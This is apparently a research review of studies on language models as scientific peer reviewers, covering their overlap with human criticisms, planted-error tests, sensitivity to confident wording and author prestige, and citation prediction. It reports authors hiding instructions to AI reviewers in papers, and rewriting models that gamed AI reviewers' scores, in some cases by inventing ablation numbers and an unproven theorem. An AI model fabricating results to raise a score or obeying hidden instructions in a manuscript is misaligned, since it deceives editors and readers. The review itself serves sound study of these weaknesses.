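One model raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, almost the same share as a second human raised (26%). Three models together commented on 83% of the places that a human reviewer criticised, but made the same complaint in only 46% of cases. They missed about 41% of the human criticisms that had passed all three questions. Of the models' criticisms, 26% were points that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 82% of these points correct, but gave them the top significance grade somewhat less often than the points that humans had also raised.

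The models' criticisms also overlapped more than those of human reviewers. When every criticism in one review is paired with every criticism in another review of the same paper, 21% of the pairs match if both reviewers are models, compared with 3.4% if both are human. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, since shorter lists produce a higher match rate for the same overlap. If two lists of n criticisms share a fraction c, about c/n of the pairs match. If the models shared 26% of their criticisms, as humans do, their average of 4.2 criticisms per review would give a match rate of 0.26/4.2, or about 6%. The actual rate is more than three times as high, even though the models come from three companies. A panel of models therefore offers much less variety than its size suggests.

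### Correct criticisms with the wrong weight

The scientists also left comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted these 260 into 16 categories. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a model did not know the field's norms. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper from CERN for not providing the details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but a scientist explained that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. In another 46 comments, the scientists objected to demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

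In 37 comments, the problem was a factual error in which a model said the paper lacked something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-pollution study had not corrected a known bias in its data, although the manuscript described the correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the way the agents summarise earlier material when they run out of room for it. The other common complaints were repetition among the three models (28 comments) and vague or wordy reviews (24).

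Scientists mostly praised the models for laborious checking. They credited them with statistical and methodological rigour in 45 comments and with reading the submitted code in 28. For a paper on neural networks in quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. The expert was impressed and admitted that they rarely check code because it takes so long.

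Kim and colleagues turned the study into a benchmark of 78 papers, PeerReview Bench, in which a language model grades the criticisms instead of the scientists. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that pass all three questions, and recall is the share of the best human criticisms that the reviewer also raises. Newer models did not have clearly higher recall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, while GPT-5.4 scored 26.6%, down from 32.3% for GPT-5.2. The five-criticism limit explains part of the low recall, since GPT-5.4 reached 42.3% when it could write up to fifteen.

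The benchmark's precision figures deserve less trust. The automatic grader passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while scientists passed 60.0% in the main study. The papers and reviews were not identical in the two cases, but a gap this large suggests that the grader is lenient. On significance, the grading model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave the same grade as a scientist 56.7% of the time, close to the 60% agreement between scientists. However, a grader that called every criticism significant would have agreed nearly as often, because about 55% of the correct criticisms in the main study received the top grade.

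### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, tested AI reviews on live submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that every main-track paper that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. The system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

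The system first converts each PDF to text, because GPT-5 misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then examines the paper in five stages:

- Story: whether the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the evidence fit together.
- Presentation: whether the paper is clear and well organised.
- Evaluations: whether the baselines, data and statistics support the claims. The model can run code here.
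- Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms and tables are right, again with code.
- Significance: how the paper compares with related published work, which the model finds by searching the web.

GPT-5 combined the findings into a draft, then revised the draft after checking it against the paper. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as revealed author identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

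Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human reviews. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the largest differences in favour of the AI reviews, followed by the three that went against them:

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
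| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggested useful improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggested useful improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Made technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

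Respondents also wrote 320 usable comments. The most frequent criticism was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty, significance and impact, and the second was that they focused on minor issues. One author described exhaustive checklists that didn't show which problems most affected the scientific contribution. Biswas and colleagues list the system's difficulty in ranking issues by importance as one of its main limitations.

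Participation was voluntary, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Authors favoured the AI reviews more than committee members did, which may have been because they were comparing AI reviews that gave no verdict with human reviews that recommended rejection. The complaint about importance is harder to attribute to resentment, because it also appears in responses that otherwise praise the system.

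### Missing baselines and computing costs

If models have mainly learned reviewing conventions, they should keep raising the same stock objections. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez examined this in reviews of the 300 ICLR 2026 papers in their sample. They converted every stated weakness into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then automatically grouped similar weaknesses into 14 themes, such as unclear writing, limited novelty and missing ablations.

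Human and model reviews shared several of the major themes. But weak comparisons with baselines came up more often in reviews by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while computing costs came up more often in human reviews. Asking for more baselines is one of the easiest criticisms to make, because it fits almost any paper that proposes a method. Computing cost can be a stock objection too, though it also affects whether other researchers can use the method.

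The grouping shows only how often each theme occurs. The models' requests for another baseline may all have been justified, and human reviewers may have skipped the point because they were busy. One could test whether the models produce this complaint regardless of the paper by adding the missing baseline and checking whether the objection disappears or is replaced by a request for yet another baseline.

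### Faults planted in sound papers

Biswas and colleagues built a test called SPECS to measure whether reviews catch planted errors. They used GPT-5.4 to make 783 edits, each meant to introduce one error, to 120 papers that AAAI had accepted the year before. A language model then judged whether a review identified the specific error. People checked 40 of these judgments and unanimously accepted 39.

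The table compares a single prompt, the stage designed for each kind of error, and the final review. The last column comes from a separate check in which two people decided whether each edit in a sample was a real error that a reviewer should mention.

| Kind of error | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review | Edits both people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
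| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 61% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The system caught about three-quarters of the errors in correctness and evaluation, but fewer than half of those in significance. Significance was also the only category in which the final review did worse than the matching stage. The model had found some of these problems but left them out when it combined its findings, which fits the complaint that it is poor at choosing what to emphasise.

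However, the two checkers accepted only three of the seven significance edits they saw. If that proportion held for the whole set, many of the missed "errors" would not have been worth mentioning and a good reviewer might have left them out too, but seven edits are too few to tell. SPECS also has no human reviewers for comparison, and it doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that complained about everything would score well.

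Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, asked whether a fault in a paper's reasoning changes the review as a whole. They treated the reasoning as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main finding. Checking the later links requires little outside knowledge because everything needed is in the paper.

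They took 133 accepted papers on language processing and machine learning and used GPT-4o-mini to break one link at a time:

- A finding goes beyond its conclusions. For example, a correlation becomes a cause, or "outperforms text-only baselines" becomes "outperforms all existing models".
- A conclusion includes a result that the experiments never produced, such as an additional gain of 7% next to the real gain of 5%.
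- A result no longer supports its conclusion. In one paper, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

This gave 391 faulty versions. Annotators who saw the edits marked in the text judged that about 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness. Another 540 versions had only harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout, because reviews can vary even when the research stays the same.

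Dycke and Gurevych then ran 12 automated reviewers, including prompted versions of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 and two models fine-tuned on reviews. They measured changes in the overall score, the share of positive statements, and the number of comments on soundness. None of the 12 reviewers showed a significant difference between the faulty and harmless versions of the papers on any measure.

To summarise the size of the effect, they calculated, for each measure,

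z = |average change after faults − average change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits,

and averaged z over the three measures. The reviewers ranged from 0.018 to 0.126. Suppose that a reviewer's score changes with a standard deviation of half a point after harmless edits. A z of 0.126 for the score would then be a shift of about 0.06 points. As a check on the method, they also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered its score. It had a z of 1.70, so the test can detect a reviewer that reacts.

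The non-significant result probably rules out a large effect, but not a small one. With 391 faulty and 540 harmless versions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, ignoring that several versions come from the same paper, so the test would probably have detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more. No human reviewers read the altered papers, so the test does not show that people would do better, and they could also easily miss a single overstated sentence in a long text. The models tested are also older than the GPT-5 system that AAAI used.

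The age of the models may explain much of the contrast with SPECS, but the tests also measure different things. SPECS gives credit for any explicit mention of the error, while Dycke and Gurevych look for a change in the whole review. A review that mentions the error in place of another complaint, with no change in score, would pass SPECS but show no effect in their test.

### Finding a flaw and knowing how much it matters

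A reviewer that finds every real defect and makes no false criticisms can still rank papers wrongly if it gives every defect the same weight. In a hypothetical example, paper A has an important result and eight small defects, while paper B has one defect that invalidates its main claim. A reviewer that starts at 8 and subtracts half a point for each defect would give A a 4 and B a 7.5, even though A is the better paper.

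The evidence that models behave like this reviewer is mixed. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study graded the models' correct criticisms as more significant than those of the best human reviewers, so models can pick out serious problems when a prompt asks for only a few. But two experts often graded the same criticism differently, so human experts are not a firm standard either.

Two independent groups, one in the natural and health sciences and one in AI research, complained of misplaced emphasis in AI reviews. They assessed different systems, and both otherwise valued the reviews. An expert knows from experience which shortcomings a field accepts and which would stop anyone from relying on a result, while a model that applies one general standard to every field can list the same shortcomings without separating the serious ones from the accepted ones.

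The GPT-5 system identified most of the planted errors in correctness, so the newer models' written reviews respond to a paper's content and do more than repeat conventions. But premise 3 concerns scores, and neither the AAAI system nor the agents that Kim and colleagues tested gave any. Dycke and Gurevych did measure scores from an older generation of models, and detected no response to faulty reasoning.

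If the score fell after every planted fault, that would show only that the model penalises bad execution. To test whether the score also depends on the value of the research, one would still need to replace an important question with a trivial one. To test whether it depends on how serious a flaw is, one could give a current model two altered copies of the same paper, one with a trivial defect and one with a defect that invalidates the main result. If premise 3 holds, the score should barely change for the first copy and fall clearly for the second.

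## How wording, length and author identity change the score

Dycke and Gurevych damaged a paper's reasoning and checked whether the review changed. The opposite test keeps the research the same and changes something that shouldn't affect the score, such as the tone of the prose or the university on the title page. If the score changes anyway, it depends partly on something other than the research, which counts against premise 3.

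### Changing one feature at a time

A controlled test compares a model's scores for two versions of a paper that report the same research but differ in one surface feature. Researchers also need repeated reviews of identical text, because a model's score for the same paper often changes between runs.

If the standard deviation of a single score is σ, the difference between two reviews of the same text has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the average difference over n papers has a standard error of √2 × σ/√n. With σ = 0.5, a gap of half a point on one paper could easily be chance, because chance differences are typically about 0.7. Over 500 papers the standard error is only 0.03, so even an average gap of 0.1 is unlikely to be chance.

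Correlations across different papers are easier to collect, but they can't separate the effect of style from the effect of quality. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o-mini score 117,650 journal articles and found that articles with longer abstracts tended to score higher. They thought it plausible that those articles were simply better.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared how strongly complex prose correlates with models' scores and with human experts' scores. If complex prose merely accompanies good research, the two correlations should be about equal. They took 99,277 articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment and averaged the scores that three OpenAI models gave to the titles and abstracts. They measured complexity mainly by the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which rises with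 sentence length and syllables per word.

More complex abstracts had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 subject areas, but higher expert scores in only nine. In engineering, complexity had a correlation of 0.215 with ChatGPT scores and 0.073 with expert scores. Longer abstracts had higher ChatGPT scores in 22 areas and lower ones in seven, with correlations of 0.218 in history and −0.311 in clinical medicine. Expert scores were related to length in only 15 areas, and in 12 of those, longer abstracts had lower scores.

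Part of the gap between ChatGPT and the experts may come from noise. The experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article its department's average, a rough measure that weakens any correlation with the scores. The gap remained in a check on 3,000 articles with individual scores, but those scores were Thelwall's own estimates. Noise is a poor explanation for the significantly lower scores that experts gave complex abstracts in six areas, including philosophy and education.

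A controlled test gives a different answer on complexity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 papers along six dimensions, in opposite directions, and five models review the results. These are the average changes from the original's overall score:

| Feature | More of it | Less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on comparisons and patterns in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
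| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Broad framing of the findings | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Complex vocabulary and sentences made almost no difference to the score. The correlation with complexity may therefore reflect something that often accompanies complex prose, such as technical subject matter. Alternatively, the older models, which read only abstracts, may have given higher scores because of the complexity itself.

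How assertively a paper presents its findings did affect its score, but some of these rewrites changed more than style. The rewriting models were instructed to preserve the findings, but they could reorganise tables and reinterpret results, and the automatic checks covered only structural items such as citations, labels and code. Framing a finding more broadly can also change the claim.

Li and colleagues found that rewriting tended to raise low scores and lower high ones. Noise alone would produce some of this pattern, since a paper with an unusually low score on one run will usually score higher on the next, even if its wording stays the same.

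### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

*Style over Substance?* controlled the content more tightly. It used 504 ICLR 2026 papers, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four styles: confident, cautious, native English speaker and non-native English speaker. The prompts required it to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term, and roughly the same length. It was given only one section at a time, which left less opportunity to bring in material from elsewhere in the paper.

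Confidence here means the balance between hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the cautious versions had 13.6, so the cautious versions differed much more from the original style. The original papers had 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 3.2, and the cautious versions had 0.7.

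The checks mostly suggested that the rewording had preserved the content. Matching passages scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for similarity in meaning, although this measure could easily miss a single changed number. A stricter measure of factual consistency gave 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the cautious ones, which rose to 0.935 when hedges and boosters were removed. About 80% of sentences in the confident versions and 72% in the cautious versions were identical to the originals.

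Six models then reviewed the papers and scored them from 1 to 10. A score above 4.5 counted as acceptance. The last column gives the standard deviation across repeated reviews of the same text.

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Cautious | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.48 |
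| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.49 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% | 0.85 |

All six models favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. Its scores for the confident versions were 0.41 points higher on average, about 13 times the standard error that its run-to-run variation would produce. It still favoured the confident versions with three shorter review prompts, which were tested on 126 of the papers.

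Some of the changed decisions are noise, which is why a few papers passed only in their cautious version. The net effect was 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores vary much more between runs. The wording also affected scores from Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL, but their decisions hardly changed because both models scored almost every paper far above the threshold.

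The models also rated soundness, significance, evidence and clarity separately, and all six rated the confident versions higher on all four. An effect on clarity alone would have been defensible, but the significance rating is meant to reflect the importance of the research, so its change with the wording is direct evidence against premise 3. The shifts were modest, however, so the scores may still depend mostly on other things, including the research itself.

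Language proficiency had little effect. The native versions used a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences than the non-native ones, which contained no deliberate mistakes. No model scored either version significantly higher overall. Four of the six models rated the native versions as slightly clearer, which is a reasonable response to the difference in writing.

The native and non-native rewrites differed enough to reveal a bias if there had been one. When a prompt told the models to give substantial weight to writing style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. But papers with real grammatical errors might fare worse than these polished non-native versions.

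The confidence effect is mostly a penalty for added caution. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by about 0.1 points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored those versions 0.55 points lower. The rewrites dropped all references to appendices, so they differed from the originals in more than tone. Most authors would probably gain little by asking a model to make their paper sound more certain.

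In a further test on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a program inserted hedges into the confident versions, and all three models gave them lower scores. But inserting boosters into the cautious versions also lowered the scores. Automatic insertions can make sentences awkward, which may explain part of both drops.

### Whether hedging is useful information

Authors know things about their work that readers don't, such as how many runs failed before one succeeded. In an ordinary paper, "may improve accuracy" could be a sign that the authors have doubts, which is useful information for a reviewer. The hedged sentence also claims less than "improves accuracy", so a slightly lower significance score could be reasonable.

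This defence does not easily explain why hedging lowered the scores for soundness and evidence. The same results support a weak claim at least as well as a strong one, so hedging should have left these scores unchanged or raised them. A drop would be reasonable only if the hedges pointed to problems the paper didn't report. In the experiment they couldn't, because Claude Opus 5 added them without knowing anything about how the research had gone. A reviewer who sees only one version can't know how the hedges were added, but can compare the claims with the results instead of relying on the authors' tone.

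Some of the rewrites changed more than tone. In an example from *Style over Substance?*, "evaluate" becomes "attempt to assess", which could mean that the assessment failed. A careful human reviewer might also give that version a lower score, so the 21.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably overstates the effect of wording alone.

Even if hedging is informative now, it would become less so once authors knew that reviewers penalised it. Hullman's warning about visible signals of quality applies here, because removing a "may" takes no effort. Authors who describe their uncertainty honestly would be at a disadvantage.

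### Agreement with people can hide a bias

*Style over Substance?* compared three models with human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human scores, with an alignment of 0.882, compared with 0.835 for a human reviewer. Confident wording also affected its scores the most of the three. GLM 4.7, which was not part of this comparison, lowered its average score for cautious papers even more than Claude did.

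Alignment measures the average error as a share of the whole scale, so a bias of this size can change it only slightly. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered every score by 0.41 points on its scale of 1 to 10, its alignment could change by at most 0.41/9, or about 0.05, and a correlation would not change.

The measure also favours scores near the middle, because most papers have average scores there. A program that gave every ICLR paper the same average score would reach an estimated alignment of 0.87. Claude Sonnet 4.6 separates accepted from rejected papers to some extent, but its high alignment is not evidence that it ignores style.

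### Rewriting a paper for the reviewer

Authors can use a language model to revise a paper to raise its score from an automated reviewer. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) call this "paper laundering" in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 the text of 60 ICLR 2026 papers and an AI review of each, and asked for a version that would score higher. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

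Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as stylistic, and most were, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But when they inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found an ablation with invented numbers in one and a new theorem without a proof in another. The average gain therefore reflects both better presentation and fabricated content. One would expect an invented ablation to raise the score from a reviewer that rewards conventions, though nobody tested whether this one did.

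The rewriting added a net of about 23 hedging words per paper, which seems at odds with the penalty for caution. The models may have added many of these hedges in response to specific complaints, since the prompts asked them to address the reviewer's criticisms and limit each claim to what the evidence supports. The cautious versions in *Style over Substance?* had far more hedges, spread throughout the text.

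When Li and colleagues strengthened all six features at once, rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 produced substantial gains, but those by GPT-5.5 produced almost none. Giving the rewriter a review of the paper did not consistently work better than a second rewrite without one. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

A rewrite that raises one model's score may well raise other models' scores too, because the scores are correlated. In the 60 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49. Scores from two human reviewers of the same ICLR 2026 paper correlated at only 0.18 before the authors replied, and scores from a model and a human at 0.15.

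If models and people based their scores on the same things, a model's scores and a human's would have a correlation of √(0.49 × 0.18) ≈ 0.30, according to the formula for two noisy measures. The actual correlation is half that, so part of what the models agree on seems to have little influence on human scores. That part could be a shared preference for certain wording or real flaws that hurried reviewers miss. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 60 papers.

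The models' written reviews were also repetitive. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews. Among actual ICLR reviews that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated, the most common phrase appeared in 0.8%. Much of the repetition probably comes from using one model with one prompt.

### Names and institutions

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an author's name and university change how GPT-4o-mini assesses a paper. The study gave the model ten recent papers from the journal *PNAS* under invented author names, combining 40 names that suggested different genders and ethnicities with four real universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige, and two less prominent public universities in the same states represented low prestige. The model assessed each combination 50 times, and also assessed versions without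 an author. Each round used five separate prompts. As an editor, the model gave a quality score and decided whether to reject the paper immediately. As a reviewer, it gave a quality score, comments and a recommendation.

Papers shown with an author from a low-prestige university received lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences. When the model acted as editor, this result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Showing any author reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Prestige had a smaller effect on rejection, and this effect was mostly not significant after the correction. Relative to men, women fared worse at the low-prestige universities than at Harvard and Stanford, both in reviewer scores and in recommendations to reject.

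The 80,000 responses to each prompt measure the model's random variation precisely, but they cover only ten papers, four universities and one small model from 2024. Howell and colleagues cite two other experiments with similar results. In one, which used more than 1,000 economics papers, language models gave higher ratings when a paper carried the name of a prominent male author or an elite institution. The other tested nine models on machine-learning papers and found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions and smaller gender effects that varied by model. According to *Style over Substance?*, earlier work by some of the same researchers found that seniority and publication history also affect the models' reviews.

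Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities, removes these effects as long as the model can't work out who wrote the paper. ICLR and NeurIPS use it, so prestige is unlikely to explain much of the agreement between models and human scores on anonymised submissions. But GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers from text without names, because earlier versions or press coverage had reached its training data. Howell and colleagues had to change the titles and abstracts to stop it. A reviewer with web search could find out who wrote any paper already online as a preprint.

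### Similar biases in human reviewers

Human reviewers favour prestige too. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, which Howell and colleagues cite, double-blind review lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. Even under double-blind review, reviewers often recognise senior authors. The evidence on gender is mixed. An analysis of 145 journals found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions.

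People may be more biased about language proficiency than current models are. *Style over Substance?* cites an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) in which reviewers rated abstracts lower when the same content was written in non-native-like English, although the evidence was preliminary. At the medical journal *Stroke*, submissions from non-English-speaking countries received lower priority scores, even after researchers adjusted for other differences. Neither study used the same texts as the tests on models, so the effect sizes are not comparable.

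The effect of confident wording is harder to compare between human and model reviewers. A simulated peer review by Sayegh and colleagues (2024) found a modest association between writing style and recommendations, but an association across papers has the same weakness as the correlations with abstract length. A fair comparison would give human reviewers the confident and cautious versions of the same ICLR papers. If the reviewers' scores fell as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, the model would be reproducing a human habit, which might explain some of its agreement with conference scores.

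Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' biases do less damage than a model's because different reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. This holds for personal quirks but not for a bias that most reviewers share, such as a preference for famous universities. Their stronger argument is that a model is easier to game. If a conference uses a publicly available model, authors can test draft after draft on it before submitting, which they can't do with the people who will review the paper.

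## Whether scores predict later citations

Agreement with reviewers is evidence that a model judges papers well only to the extent that the reviewers were right. Checking the reviewers requires evidence from outside the review process, and citations are the easiest to collect because databases such as Semantic Scholar already count them. The citations come from thousands of researchers who never saw the reviews. If a significant paper is one that later researchers will use, citations are a natural test of premise 1, that conference scores measure significance.

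Citation counts are an imperfect measure even of how much a paper is used. Cortes and Lawrence point out that they miss adoption in industry and influence on public policy. A paper in a popular subfield has more potential citers than an equally good paper elsewhere. When Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between scores and citations grew stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. Famous authors also attract readers, which reviewers of anonymous submissions can't take into account. Acceptance at a major conference brings publicity, so a high score can cause citations as well as predict them. Some important papers aren't recognized until years after publication.

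### Human scores and the range of papers

Hoepner and colleagues compared the mean review score of accepted papers with the logarithm of their average citations per month. The logarithm keeps a few very highly cited papers from dominating the result. They used papers from before 2024 with at least one citation. The correlation was 0.148 for 4,920 ICLR papers, and between 0.085 and 0.103 for NeurIPS papers from 2021, 2022 and 2023.

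Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for the NeurIPS 2014 papers seven years after the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.051 (standard error 0.049). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared at other venues, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

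*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) offers a different explanation for the low figure. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and when scores hardly differ, they can't explain much of the difference in citations. Suppose the correlation across all submissions is R, and the scores in a sample have a standard deviation u times as large as in the full pool. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the sample is

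r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²).

If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, u is about 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. With R = 0.3, the formula gives a correlation of 0.15 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence also found 0.22 for rejected papers, but their 0.051 for accepted papers is about two standard errors below 0.15. The narrower range of scores among accepted papers therefore explains much of the gap between the two groups, but perhaps not all of it.

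Huang and Zhou report a much higher correlation, 0.568, for 126 ICLR 2025 papers. These come from their sample of 232 papers spread across the score scale, in which human scores have a standard deviation of 2.16, compared with 1.16 in the full pool. Solving the formula for R puts the results on a common footing:

| Papers | Published correlation | u | Estimate for all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
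| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 0.051 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | 0.085–0.103 | 0.49 | 0.17–0.21 |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 0.148 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| ICLR 2025, spread across the scale | 0.568 | 1.86 | 0.35 |

The two ICLR results differ by almost a factor of four as published, but become 0.28 and 0.35. These estimates are rough because they assume that conferences accept strictly by score and that the 126 papers have the same spread as the 232, and because they mix Pearson and rank correlations.

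The 126 papers are also unusual because Huang and Zhou could include only those with a DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers assign) and at least one citation, which favours formally published work. The citations cover only 17 months. Human scores correlated with citations at 0.430 among the 74 accepted papers and 0.408 among the 34 rejected ones, so the publicity from acceptance can't be the only reason for the overall correlation. Huang and Zhou cite Tran and colleagues (2020), who found lower correlations within each group in the ordinary pool, at 0.17 among accepted posters at ICLR 2020 and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers.

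NeurIPS 2014 asked reviewers to forecast each paper's impact separately from the overall score, which is not meant purely as a forecast. Reviewers marked each paper as either potentially having a major impact on part of the community or unlikely to have much impact. According to the instructions, a technically strong paper might lead to little further research, while a flawed one could open a new direction. Among accepted papers, the impact score had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, which is weak but stronger than the overall score's correlation.

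The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. It predicted citations better than the reviewers' explicit forecast did, although it was not meant to assess the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also makes a paper easier to cite. Topic could produce the same pattern, since reviewers know popular subfields better and papers in them get more citations.

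### Model scores on the same papers

Huang and Zhou also compared citations with the scores that GPT-4o-mini gave the 126 papers based on their titles and abstracts. The model scored the papers one at a time (direct rating), in groups of five, and through pairwise comparisons converted to Elo ratings.

| Scores | Correlation with citations | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with citations, controlling for human scores |
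|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 0.568 | – | – |
| Group rating | 0.380 | 0.242 | 0.304 |
| Elo | 0.308 | 0.353 | 0.140 |
| Direct rating | 0.238 | 0.293 | 0.090 |

All three methods predicted citations less well than the human reviewers did. The last column shows whether the model adds anything to the human scores. If the model correlates with citations at a and with human scores at b, and human scores correlate with citations at h, the partial correlation is

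(a − bh) / √((1 − b²)(1 − h²)).

After controlling for reviewer scores, group rating's correlation with citations is (0.380 − 0.242 × 0.568) / √(0.941 × 0.677) = 0.304. The correlations for the other two methods fall to values that chance could explain, so their link to citations comes mostly from what they share with the reviewers. Of the three methods, group rating agrees least with the reviewers but adds the most information about citations. It was also the only method whose scores correlated significantly with citations among accepted papers (0.330).

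Huang and Zhou present this as a result to test further, with good reason. The 95% interval for the 0.304 is wide, from 0.129 to 0.460. Their main comparison averaged the group scores over three runs but used only one run for each of the other methods, and averaging reduces noise. It is also unclear what the scores reflect when the model is given five papers together. They could reflect importance, but they could equally reflect which paper has the most fashionable topic.

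In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had open models review papers from OpenReview and compared the scores with citations over five years. Scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b predicted citations better than human scores did, with a correlation of 0.21 compared with 0.14. Both correlations are low, and the model had an advantage because papers with a five-year citation record were probably public long before its training ended. It may have read later work that praised or built on them.

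Akella and colleagues also tested whether scores could identify "hit" papers, those in the top 1% of their field by citations. The AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.600 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.573 for human reviewers and 0.526 for another model, Qwen3-Next. The test set deliberately included hits that human reviewers had scored low and ordinary papers that they had scored high. This selection lowers the human AUC but has little effect on the models' AUCs, so gpt-oss-120b's small lead is not evidence that it predicts hits better among ordinary submissions.

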